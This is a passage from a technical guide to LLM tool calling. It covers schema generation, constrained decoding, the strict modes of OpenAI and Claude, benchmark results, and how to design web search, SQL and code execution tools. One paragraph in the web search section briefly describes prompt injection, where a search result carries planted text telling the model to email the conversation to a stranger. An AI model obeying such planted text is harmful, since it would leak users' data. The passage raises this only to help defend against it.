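Pydantic converts the `date` type to a string with the format `date`, `Literal` to an enum, and `ge` and `le` to the minimum and maximum. Zod's equivalent of `Literal` is `z.enum(["single", "double", "family"])`. OpenAI's helper functions, `pydantic_function_tool` and `zodFunction`, don't support every feature of either library.

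Generated schemas can still contain mistakes. The code that Sharma prints for mem0 declares `agent_id: str` with a default of `None`. The resulting schema allows only a string but gives null as the default, so a call that explicitly sends null fails validation. Declaring the field as `str | None` fixes this. Rules that a developer writes in ordinary Python, such as one that compares two fields, don't appear in the generated schema, so the model can follow them only if a description explains them.

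## Enforcing the schema during generation

By default, the model sees the schema for `book_room` but can still write `"guests": "two"`. Strict mode prevents this through constrained decoding. As the model writes its call, the provider's software blocks every token that would break the schema. In Anthropic's passenger example, Claude then has to supply the number `2` rather than the string `"2"`, but the schema can't ensure that two people are actually travelling.

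### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then picks one, either the most likely token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities. Constrained decoding adds a check before the pick:

1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every text the schema permits.
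2. A parser follows the text written so far and keeps track of its state, such as which field is open.
3. From that state, the software works out which tokens may come next.
4. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
5. It picks a token, updates the parser's state and returns to step 3, until the call is complete.

A simplified grammar for the weather tool has three rules:

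```
call   ::= '{"city": ' string ', "units": ' units '}'
units  ::= '"celsius"' | '"fahrenheit"'
string ::= '"' character* '"'
```

At the start, the model can write only an opening brace. Inside the city's name it can write almost anything. After `"units": "` it can write only a token that begins one of the two permitted words, such as `c` or `fahr`.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the allowed tokens precisely. If the text so far is *x*, a token *v* is allowed when some continuation *y* makes the whole text *xvy* valid. Let *A* be the set of allowed tokens and *p(v)* the model's own probability for *v*. The new probability is then:

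$$
p'(v) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} & \text{if } v \in A \\[1ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Suppose a user asks for the temperature in kelvin. When the model reaches the `units` field, it gives kelvin a probability of 0.60, celsius 0.30 and fahrenheit 0.10. (For simplicity, each word is one token here.) The enum lacks kelvin, so the decoder sets kelvin's probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum, 0.40. Celsius rises to 0.75 and fahrenheit to 0.25. The most likely call is now valid but wrong, and nothing in it shows that kelvin originally had the highest probability.

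This does little harm in a weather lookup, because the model can convert the answer to kelvin afterwards. But if the tool sets the temperature of a laboratory oven and the user asks for 300 kelvin (27°C), the call `{"value": 300, "units": "celsius"}` passes the schema and heats the oven to 300°C. A developer can reduce this risk by adding a value such as `other` to the enum and explaining in the description when to use it.

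Constrained decoding also works one token at a time, so it guarantees that a valid ending exists but not that the ending is sensible. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which the answer to a sum is 89000 and the model is about to write "89,000". The grammar blocks the comma, and the model might then add an extra zero and write 890000.

The check has to be fast because vocabularies are large, with 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Older software tested many of these tokens individually at every step. In tests with JSON schemas, Li and colleagues' method finds the allowed tokens up to 30 times faster than earlier methods, and models run at close to their normal speed. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that constraints reduced output per second by 5% to 21% in vLLM, a program for running open models. Constraints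 can also speed up generation, because when the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field, the software can insert the text without running the model. With function-call schemas, Geng and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token for Guidance, a constrained decoding library that does this, compared with 15.4 without constraints and about 30 for two other libraries.

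### Strict mode at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both providers use constrained decoding when the tool definition includes `"strict": true`, but they accept different parts of JSON Schema. The table draws on OpenAI's guide to function calling, OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*.

| | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| If the definition omits `strict` | Responses API tries to apply it; Chat Completions leaves it off | Off |
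| Optional fields | None: every field is required, and `null` stands for a missing value | Yes, up to 24 per request |
| `additionalProperties` | `false` on every object | `false` on every object |
| Limits on numbers | `minimum`, `maximum`, `multipleOf` | None |
| Limits on array length | `minItems`, `maxItems` | `minItems` of 0 or 1 |
| `pattern` | Yes | Simple patterns |
| Unions | `anyOf`, but not at the top level | `anyOf`, with at most 16 union fields per request |
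| Recursive schemas | Yes | No |
| Main size limits | 5,000 properties, 10 levels of nesting, 1,000 enum values | 20 strict tools, 180 seconds to compile |

The finished `book_room` schema shows how much this matters. It has numeric limits on `guests`, `nights` and the price, all of which OpenAI enforces. Claude's API rejects the schema with a 400 error because of them. Anthropic's software libraries can rewrite such a schema: they remove the limit, add a note such as `{minimum: 1}` to the field's description, and in some cases check the reply against the original schema. For a short range, a developer can use an enum, as Anthropic does in its own flight example:

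```json
"guests": {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]}
```

Claude allows optional fields, so the tool for changing bookings can distinguish a missing `note` from a null one, which isn't possible in OpenAI's strict mode. But optional fields and union types, including `["string", "null"]`, add a lot of work for Claude's grammar compiler. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar. A request can therefore stay within every published limit and still fail with the message "Schema is too complex for compilation." Anthropic advises reserving strict mode for tools where a malformed call would do real damage, and then making more parameters required.

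The default for `strict` differs between OpenAI's two interfaces, which can mislead a developer who uses both. If a definition omits `strict`, the Responses API tries to convert the schema to meet strict mode's requirements. If it can't, it falls back to ordinary calls without an error, and the only sign is `strict: false` on the tool in the response. Chat Completions doesn't attempt the conversion. With an explicit `"strict": true`, an unsuitable schema causes an error in either interface, so a developer who depends on strict mode should always set it explicitly.

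A new schema also takes time to compile. Anthropic keeps the compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Changing the schema's structure forces a new compilation, but changing only a name or description doesn't. OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about the delay. One passage limits it to fine-tuned models, while another applies it to the first request with any schema. An application that needs a fast first reply could send a test request when it starts. Anthropic warns against putting health information in a schema, for example as enum values, because stored schemas don't have the same protection as messages.

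OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema, while Claude writes all the required fields first. The order affects quality because a model can't use a field it hasn't written yet. If a schema has an optional `evidence` field above a required `decision`, Claude writes the decision before the evidence. Making both fields required fixes this.

### MCP schemas that strict modes reject

Before MCP opened its input schemas to all of JSON Schema in July 2026, it allowed only `type`, `properties` and `required` at the top level, which must still be an object. One reason that Model Context Protocol gives for the change is a common kind of tool that looks up a record by ID or by name:

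```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer_id": {"type": "string"},
    "name": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "oneOf": [
    {"required": ["customer_id"]},
    {"required": ["name"]}
  ]
}
```

Neither strict mode accepts this schema. OpenAI doesn't allow a union at the top level or optional fields anywhere. Claude doesn't support `oneOf`, and replacing it with `anyOf` doesn't help, because Claude's API rejects `anyOf` next to `type` or `properties`. The application can get round both restrictions by moving the choice down one level:

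```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "lookup": {
      "anyOf": [
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {"customer_id": {"type": "string"}},
          "required": ["customer_id"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        },
        {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {"name": {"type": "string"}},
          "required": ["name"],
          "additionalProperties": false
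        }
      ]
    }
  },
  "required": ["lookup"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The application then has to take the argument out of `lookup` before forwarding the call to the MCP server. This is practical for a few known tools, but an application that lets users connect any server can't rewrite every schema by hand. It can use strict mode for the schemas that qualify, send the others without it, and check their arguments itself. The Agentic AI Foundation recommends checking arguments after generation in any case, since only some constrained decoding software can enforce the new keywords.

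### How many schemas the software accepts

Geng and colleagues collected about 10,000 real schemas and tested six constrained decoding systems, four of them open source. They recorded how often each system accepted a schema and how often the model's output was then valid. In the selected results below, the easy GitHub schemas have 10 to 30 fields, and the hard ones have 100 to 500.

| Share of schemas | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, hard |
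|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints: valid output | 90% | 65% | 13% |
| Guidance: accepted | 98% | 90% | 60% |
| Guidance: valid output | 96% | 86% | 41% |
| XGrammar: accepted | 100% | 91% | 69% |
| XGrammar: valid output | 93% | 79% | 28% |
| OpenAI: accepted | 89% | 30% | 9% |
| OpenAI: valid output | 89% | 29% | 9% |

OpenAI accepted far fewer schemas but almost always produced valid output for those it accepted. XGrammar accepted most schemas, but its output for the hard ones was often invalid. On a separate set of official test cases, XGrammar allowed output that the schema forbids in 38 of 45 categories, while Guidance did so in only one. A developer who runs an open model therefore can't assume that the software enforces all of a schema just because it accepts it.

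The open systems ran a very small Llama model, so their rates of valid output aren't comparable with OpenAI's. The researchers publish the benchmark under the Guidance project's own account, so Guidance's ranking warrants some caution. The results are from 2025, and OpenAI may well accept more schemas now. Most tools' schemas are closer to those in the function-call column, where OpenAI already accepted about nine in ten.

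Rejection was still a problem in 2026, at least for larger schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDF documents. When the schema was only part of the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts (51%) produced valid output. With the providers' structured output modes, which use constrained decoding to guarantee valid output, the number fell to 77 (37%). The main cause was a résumé schema with 31 fields, which all three providers rejected in structured mode. It had produced valid output in 26 of 42 attempts when it was in the prompt, so it accounts for 26 of the 30 lost results.

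### Grammars for free-text tools

Some arguments fit badly into JSON. A block of code needs an escape character before every quotation mark, and a query language has rules that JSON Schema can't express. OpenAI's `custom` tools take plain text instead, and the developer can restrict that text with a regular expression or with a grammar written in Lark, a notation for describing languages. This grammar is for a made-up tool that filters a shop's products:

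```
start: condition (" and " condition)*
condition: FIELD " " OPERATOR " " NUMBER
FIELD: "price" | "stock" | "rating"
OPERATOR: "<" | ">" | "="
NUMBER: /[0-9]{1,6}/
```

The grammar goes into the tool definition as a string:

```json
{
  "type": "custom",
  "name": "filter_products",
  "description": "Filters the catalogue. Example: price < 50 and stock > 0. Prices are in euros.",
  "format": {"type": "grammar", "syntax": "lark", "definition": "..."}
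}
```

A Lark grammar can allow the model to write `price < 50 and stock > 0` but not `cheap lamps`. In Lark, names in capitals are terminals, the smallest pieces of text, and names in lower case are rules that combine them. The software matches terminals first and always takes the longest match. If a developer defines free text as a terminal and expects a rule to stop it at the next keyword, the terminal will match the keyword too. OpenAI therefore recommends defining any pattern that contains free text as a single terminal, with a fixed maximum length and explicit spaces.

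The API rejects grammars that are too complex. Even an accepted grammar can push the model into producing text unlike anything in its training, and the result may be long, repetitive output that is meaningless even though it follows the grammar. OpenAI recommends tightening the grammar, explaining it in the tool's description, adding examples to the prompt and trying a higher reasoning setting.

### Valid calls and correct calls

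Verma used version 4 of BFCL to measure how much schema constraints improve tool calls. Three open models each answered 200 requests, with and without the constraint.

| Model | Valid calls, unconstrained | Valid, constrained | Correct calls, unconstrained | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |

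The constraint made no difference to the two models whose calls were already valid. For Qwen3-8B, it raised validity by 15.5 percentage points (about 31 calls) and accuracy by 5.5 (11 calls). If the other calls stayed the same, only about a third of the repaired calls were correct, compared with more than 60% of those that were valid from the start, so the malformed calls were probably responses to harder requests. Verma suggests that the gain came from calls with the right content in the wrong format.

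Frontier models have less to gain: by Yu and colleagues' count, perfect enforcement would have prevented only about one failed call in fifty.

Enforcing the schema can do small models more harm than good. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters created calendar events from 200 requests. Every call was valid whether the format was only described in the prompt or enforced during generation, but enforcement reduced the share of correct calls from 91.5% to 48.0%. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the call specified 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept.

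This result is odd, though. A perfect constraint shouldn't block any part of a call that is already valid, so a model that always takes its most likely token should write the same call with or without it. The constraint must have excluded something that the schema allows, such as a different order of fields, or else the two set-ups differed in some other way. Of the 104 wrong calls, 102 had an error only in the duration, which looks more like a fault specific to this combination of model, schema and software than a general loss of ability. Developers could still run into this fault, and they wouldn't catch it by checking validity alone.

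### Whether constraints harm reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models did worse on reasoning tasks under format restrictions. According to Geng and colleagues, Will Kurt replied that the decline came from inadequate prompts and badly designed schemas. They then ran three of the disputed tasks on Llama-3.1-8B with Kurt's prompts, and constraints never lowered the score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 80.1% without constraints to between 81.6% and 83.8% with them, depending on the software.

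Verma used the same model on 200 GSM8K problems and found the opposite. His experiment separates the effect of asking for JSON from the effect of enforcing it:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON did little harm and sometimes helped, but enforcing it lowered Llama's score by 25.3 points. The schema most likely explains the conflict with Geng and colleagues' results. Their schema has a `reasoning` field before the `answer` field, so the model can work through the problem before answering. Verma's chapter doesn't list the fields of his schema, so this is a guess.

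Ray's results support the guess. In a smaller experiment with four models, 26.8% of answers were correct when the schema had room only for the answer. Adding a field for a rationale raised this to 36.5%. Letting the model reason in free text first, and putting the answer into JSON afterwards, gave 40.7%. Ray's advice is to "reason free, constrain late". The example schema in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* similarly puts an array of solution steps before `final_answer`.

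Even loose constraints can make some models less accurate. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) compared plain generation with a mode that enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. First-attempt accuracy changed by ten points or less for at least 15 of the 21 models, but Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%, while a small Qwen model that had failed every task rose to 75%. The test had only four tasks, each repeated ten times, so each task accounts for 25 points of a model's accuracy.

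*ExtractBench* has the most relevant figures for large hosted models. The table gives the share of fields each model extracted correctly, with the schema in the prompt and with structured mode.

| Model | Credit agreements, prompt | Credit agreements, structured | Research papers, prompt | Research papers, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 83.1% | 6.2% | 51.0% |
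| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 88.5% | 5.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4% | 83.8% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

These results don't look like a general loss of reasoning ability. Ferguson and colleagues emphasise GPT-5's drop on credit agreements and suggest that constraints may compete with the model's attention to the document. But the other three models changed by less than four points on credit agreements, and all four improved on research papers, which require much longer output. The Claude models are missing from this comparison because they couldn't read the long agreements.

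Tam and colleagues' warning therefore applies to schemas that leave no room for reasoning before the answer, and to some small or fragile models. Kurt's reply applies when the model can reason before the constrained part begins, as a current reasoning model normally does when it calls a tool with `tool_choice` set to `auto`. No published experiment appears to test strict mode on the newest hosted models with ordinary tools, so this conclusion is inferred from similar cases. For anyone running a small open model, it is worth comparing enforced and merely requested JSON on their own tasks, counting correct calls as well as valid ones.

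### Whether strict mode makes validation unnecessary

Among the benefits of strict mode, Anthropic lists "No need to validate and retry tool calls". OpenAI's version is narrower and promises this only for incorrectly formatted responses. Anthropic's own documentation contains several exceptions to its statement:

- If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the output may not match the schema. The `stop_reason` is then `refusal`.
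- If the response reaches its length limit, the call may be incomplete. The `stop_reason` is `max_tokens`, and the application has to try again with a higher limit.
- Claude may change the capitalisation of an enum value, for example by returning "Conversation Topic 3" when the list has "Conversation topic 3". There is no error or special `stop_reason`, so the application should ignore case when it compares values.
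- Strict mode doesn't enforce numeric limits or string lengths. A call for 400 nights passes unless the application checks it.

The statement is accurate for wrong types and missing fields in a call that Claude has finished, so an application doesn't need code that turns `"2"` into 2. But if a user writes "my wife and I are bringing our son" and Claude gives the number of passengers as 2 instead of 3, the call passes all of strict mode's checks. Catching the mistake would require comparing the call with the conversation or asking the user. The application also has to check facts outside the schema, such as whether the hotel has a free room.

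Strings need particular care because their type permits almost any text. In 2026, developers on the OpenAI Community forum reported stray foreign characters and leaked reasoning inside otherwise valid string values. Others reported that the API had begun to reject schemas it used to accept. These individual complaints don't show how common the problems are, but an automated test that regularly sends each schema to the provider would catch a new rejection before users encounter it.

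## Wrapping web search, a database and code execution

A search query, a database query and a program all reach the application as strings, and a schema can check very little about a string. These tools therefore depend heavily on their descriptions and on checks in the application's code. The definitions below use OpenAI's format.

### Web search

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "web_search",
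  "description": "Searches the public web. Returns titles, sites, dates and short extracts, not whole pages. To read a page, pass its page_id to read_page. Use it for facts that change or that need a source. Do not add a year to the query unless the user asks about that year. Operators such as site: do not work.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "query": {"type": "string", "description": "A few key words, not a full sentence."},
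      "published_after": {
        "type": ["string", "null"],
        "format": "date",
        "description": "Earliest publication date, as yyyy-mm-dd. Null unless older pages would be useless."
      },
      "domains": {
        "type": "array",
        "items": {"type": "string"},
        "description": "Search only these sites. Empty to search all sites."
      },
      "max_results": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 10, "description": "Usually 5."}
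    },
    "required": ["query", "published_after", "domains", "max_results"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

Suppose that a user asks whether the made-up town of Northford still pays grants for heat pumps. The model might send these arguments (decoded here from the string that carries them):

```json
{
  "query": "Northford heat pump grant",
  "published_after": null,
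  "domains": [],
  "max_results": 5
}
```

The application returns two pages:

```json
{
  "results": [
    {
      "page_id": 1,
      "title": "Grants for heat pumps",
      "site": "northford.example",
      "published": "2024-09-02",
      "extract": "Residents can claim up to 4,000 euros until the fund runs out."
    },
    {
      "page_id": 2,
      "title": "Home energy grants 2026",
      "site": "grantfinder.example",
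      "published": "2026-01-15",
      "extract": "Compare the best heat pump offers near you."
    }
  ]
}
```

The description's instruction about years is meant to stop Claude from adding "2025" to searches needlessly, as it once did. No schema could have caught this, because every query was a valid string and the searches still returned pages. Anthropic doesn't publish the wording that fixed it. In the Northford example, adding "2026" would favour the second page, which has the year in its title, over the town's own page. The description above covers any year because a rule against one year would soon be out of date.

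The `published_after` filter limits page age better than the query does, but it can also hide good pages. Setting it to 1 January 2026 would remove the town's page, which may still be correct. Many pages have no reliable date, so the developer has to decide whether the filter drops them.

The `domains` filter suits questions that call for a particular source, such as a government department. But the model may have to guess the site's address, and a wrong guess returns an empty list. The model could then tell the user that no such page exists. To prevent this, the application can rerun the search without the filter if it returns nothing, and note in the result that it removed the filter.

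Developers also have to choose whether a search returns whole pages or only extracts, with a separate tool for reading pages. If an average page has 5,000 tokens and an extract has 100, five whole pages take up 25,000 tokens, the default limit for a tool response in Claude Code. Five extracts and one whole page take up 5,500, but the model has to make a second call. The separate tool is the better choice for most questions. Returning few results also fits Anthropic's advice to make several narrow searches instead of a broad one.

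The page-reading tool can take either a reference from the search results or any web address. If it takes any address, the model can open a page that the user names, but it can also supply an address that doesn't exist. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, used a tool of this kind called `web_fetch`, with one argument for the address and another for the format (plain text or Markdown). They left out web search because their test tasks came from public GitHub issues and a search might have found the published solutions.

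Anyone can publish a web page, so search results may contain false claims or text that imitates instructions, such as an order to email the conversation to a stranger. A label such as `extract` shows the model where the text came from, but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore the order. Customer comments in a database and files that a program prints carry the same risk. Limiting what the agent's other tools can do is a more dependable protection.

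### A database tool that accepts SQL

SQL is the standard language for querying databases, and the quickest way to connect one is a tool that runs any SQL the model writes. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) gives a typical example, `execute_sql`, whose entire description is "Executes an arbitrary SQL query against the target database." Such a tool requires no planning and can answer questions that the developer never thought of. However, the model has to work out which tables hold customers, invoices and payments, and it has to do so again for every request. A better definition supplies that information:

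```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "query_shop_db",
  "description": "Runs one PostgreSQL SELECT statement on the shop's database and returns at most 50 rows. Tables: customers(id, name, country); orders(id, customer_id, placed_on, status, total_eur); refunds(order_id, amount_eur, refunded_on). An order can have several refunds. Status is paid, pending or cancelled. Revenue means paid orders minus their refunds. Count and add up in SQL, not by reading rows.",
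  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "interpretation": {"type": "string", "description": "One sentence on what the query measures, for which dates, and what it leaves out."},
      "sql": {"type": "string", "description": "One SELECT statement that names its columns."}
    },
    "required": ["interpretation", "sql"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
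}
```

If a user asks for March's revenue, the decoded arguments might be:

```json
{
  "interpretation": "Paid orders placed in March 2026, minus all refunds on those orders.",
  "sql": "SELECT SUM(o.total_eur - COALESCE(r.refunded, 0)) AS revenue_eur FROM orders o LEFT JOIN (SELECT order_id, SUM(amount_eur) AS refunded FROM refunds GROUP BY order_id) r ON r.order_id = o.id WHERE o.status = 'paid' AND o.placed_on >= '2026-03-01' AND o.placed_on < '2026-04-01'"
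}
```

The application returns:

```json
{"columns": ["revenue_eur"], "rows": [[120]], "truncated": false}
```

The `interpretation` field comes first so that the model settles on a meaning before it writes the query. The application can also show the interpretation to the user, who may have wanted the refunds paid in March instead.

### Table structure, access and limits

A small database's schema fits in the tool description. The databases in BIRD, a widely used collection of questions with matching SQL, have about 54 columns on average, or about 800 tokens at 15 tokens per column. A company database with 2,000 columns would take 30,000 tokens, so the model needs a way to look up only the relevant parts. *M3* (2025) describes a server for hospital records with separate tools for listing the tables, inspecting one and running a query. *AgentNLQ* (2026) uses a search tool that compares the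 user's question with descriptions of the tables and with earlier queries.

Writing "read-only" in a tool's description doesn't protect the data. The program in *SQL Query Engine* (2026) opens its database connection in read-only mode, so the database rejects any statement that would change something. The system in *AgentNLQ* blocks a list of statements, such as `DELETE` and `REPLACE`, before they run. A simple keyword filter of this kind would also reject a harmless query that uses the text function `REPLACE`, and it would miss a `SELECT` that calls a stored function to change data. Because a read-only connection could still expose private data such as salaries, developers should also give the tool its own database account, with permission to read only the tables that the agent needs.

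By default, *SQL Query Engine* returns at most 50 rows. A row limit keeps results short but can lead to a wrong answer. If the model lists all customers and counts the rows, it will report 50 customers even if there are 9,000. The `truncated` field shows the model that rows are missing. A row limit also doesn't reduce the database's work. A query that returns one number may have to read a billion rows, so the application needs a time limit as well.

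### Queries that run but answer the wrong question

The revenue query above adds up each order's refunds before it joins the two tables. A simpler version joins them directly:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total_eur) - SUM(r.amount_eur) AS revenue_eur
FROM orders o LEFT JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.status = 'paid'
  AND o.placed_on >= '2026-03-01' AND o.placed_on < '2026-04-01'
```

Suppose March had two paid orders: one for 100 euros, with refunds of 10 and 20, and one for 50 euros with no refunds. The correct revenue is 120 euros. The direct join lists the first order twice, once for each refund, so the query counts 250 euros of orders, subtracts 30 in refunds and reports 220. The database raises no error, and 220 looks as plausible as 120.

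Retries don't fix queries that run but return the wrong result. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports tests of two agents on Chicago's crime records. Explicit rules in the prompt raised one agent's share of valid queries from 67.1% to 99.0%. The other agent checked its queries and retried those that failed, which repaired all 160 failures. But four to six questions in every run got a wrong result, mostly because the model had understood an ambiguous question differently or used different logic. Those queries ran normally, so nothing triggered a retry.

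Explaining the data to a model helps it answer questions about a database. Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026), in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 100 questions about a retail database. The models answered 45.5% to 50.5% correctly with only the table structure, and 67.7% to 68.7% when they also had a 4 KB document explaining the data. Such a document can specify, for example, how to calculate a return rate or whether "region" means the customer's or the store's.

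The researchers work for Cube, which sells software for maintaining such definitions, but older results from BIRD support their findings. One sentence of background per question raised GPT-4's accuracy from 34.9% to 54.9%, and that of human experts from 72.4% to 93.0%. The experts gained about as much as the model, which suggests that both mainly lacked information rather than skill in SQL. Even with the document, the three newer models got almost a third of the retail questions wrong. Each had only one attempt per question, so an agent that can look at the data first might do better.

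### Fixed queries

The alternative is to write the SQL in advance and let the model supply only the values:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "get_revenue",
  "description": "Returns revenue in euros: paid orders placed in the period, minus all refunds on those orders. It does not return profit.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "first_day": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
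      "last_day": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
    },
    "required": ["first_day", "last_day"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The application passes the two dates to the database separately from the SQL, so an argument can't become part of the statement. The developer has to handle refunds correctly only once.

*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Yi Ai, 2026) tested a more flexible version on questions about an insurance company. The model chooses measures and relationships from enums that the application generates for each question, and ordinary code turns the choices into SQL. This prevents some easy mistakes, such as omitting a person's role when querying a table that records both who holds a policy and who sold it. A query with that mistake runs but mixes up the two.

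This system answered 37 of 38 questions correctly in all three runs, compared with 21 for a model that wrote its own SQL. In 114 attempts, that model gave 29 wrong answers without raising an error, while Ai's system gave none and refused once. The comparison favours Ai's system, because Ai inspected the benchmark while developing the system and gave the other model only the table structure. Rumiantsau and Fokeev's results suggest that giving that model a short document as well would have closed part of the gap.

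The main drawback of fixed definitions is that they can't answer questions they don't cover. Ai cites a 2026 test on the same insurance data by dbt Labs, which offers a product that builds SQL from definitions. With a minimal set of definitions, the product scored 72.7% and direct SQL 64.5%. The product answered the questions its definitions covered but not the others. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite results from the same study with fuller definitions, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 100% with the product and 84.1% with direct SQL. When the product failed, it typically refused to answer, while direct SQL returned wrong numbers as if they were correct. A refusal is usually safer because the user notices it.

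Fixed tools can also be hard to use. Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, converted BIRD's questions into three sets of tools:

| Set | Tools in total | Tools offered per question | Calls needed per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| General operations, such as `filter_data` | 7 | 7 | 2.7 |
| One tool per option or column | 1,256 | 49 | 2.9 |
| One tool for each kind of question | 1,250 | 125 | 1 |

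The models completed only 7% to 47% of the tasks, and up to 50% when they could see each result before making the next call. These models date from the time of GPT-4o, so current ones would probably do much better. The study didn't test the same models on writing SQL, so the scores don't show which approach is better. They do show that giving a model 125 narrow tools replaces the task of writing SQL with a difficult choice among tools.

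A reasonable compromise is to provide fixed queries for frequent questions and figures that people will act on, and to keep the SQL tool for everything else. The model can still misuse a fixed query, for example by calling `get_revenue` when the user asked for profit. *GROUND* (2026) found that rules enforced in code held for every model and run, but the models remained unreliable at recognising an undefined measure or deciding to ask what the user meant.

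### Code execution

A tool that runs programs can use OpenAI's free-text `custom` type, so it needs no schema:

```json
{
  "type": "custom",
  "name": "run_python",
  "description": "Runs a Python 3.13 program on Linux and returns what it prints. Installed packages: numpy, pandas, matplotlib. There is no network access, so no other packages can be installed. The user's files are in /data, which is read-only. Save new files in /output, where the user can download them. Each call stops after 60 seconds. Every call starts afresh: variables are lost, but files in /output remain until the conversation ends. Send only the program, without Markdown."
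}
```

Suppose that a user uploads a file of orders and asks which countries appear in it. The model writes this program:

```python
import pandas as pd
orders = pd.read_csv("/data/orders.csv")
print("\n".join(orders["country"].unique()))
```

The application receives it in this form:

```json
{
  "type": "custom_tool_call",
  "call_id": "call_21",
  "name": "run_python",
  "input": "import pandas as pd\norders = pd.read_csv(\"/data/orders.csv\")\nprint(\"\\n\".join(orders[\"country\"].unique()))"
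}
```

The application runs the program and returns the output:

```json
{
  "type": "custom_tool_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_21",
  "output": "Spain\nPeru\nJapan"
}
```

### Why code inside JSON goes wrong

OpenAI's software added the backslashes in the call above after the model had written the program. If the tool were an ordinary function with a `code` field, the model would have to write them itself, including one before every quotation mark. A line break between two statements becomes `\n`, but the `\n` already in the program becomes `\\n`. If the model confuses the two, the JSON is still valid but the Python has a syntax error, so strict mode can't detect the mistake.

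*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* found that three models, when they had to send Python scripts through a shell tool, wrote a backslash and an "n" where the script needed a line break, so scripts of more than one line failed. GPT-4.1 scored 62.1% this way, compared with 81.9% for ordinary JSON calls, and the drop was even larger for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini. A newer model isn't necessarily safe, since GPT-5.4-mini came out seven months after GPT-5, which didn't have this problem. The paper, however, calls the three older models and suggests that later training fixed the fault.

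A missing backslash causes a different failure. In a case from *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent put C code containing `fopen("model.bin", "rb")` into a JSON field without escaping the quotation marks. The first quotation mark ended the string, which made the JSON invalid, and the application rejected the command. The developers added a repair step that looks for the next expected field or the closing brace to find the field's real closing quotation mark, then escapes every earlier one in the field. The paper reports no success rate for the repair. Strict mode could make this mistake harder to notice because, once the string has ended, the grammar permits only the rest of the JSON, so the call could be valid but contain an incomplete program.

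### Experiments with JSON and plain text

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuoteBench*, tested how well models write commands for Bash, a common command-line shell. The 56 tasks include many awkward characters. In one, a file must contain the word `date` between backticks, but a careless command runs the `date` program and saves today's date instead. Six models wrote each command either as plain text or in the JSON field of a shell tool:

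| Model | Success, plain text | Success, tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% | 85.7% |

For five of the six models, the difference was less than four percentage points. But the commands were short, and a longer program gives a model more chances to make a mistake. In *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), OpenAI gave this reason for adding free-text tools, citing inputs such as hundreds of lines of code. Yet GPT-5 scored about the same with both kinds of tool on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks.

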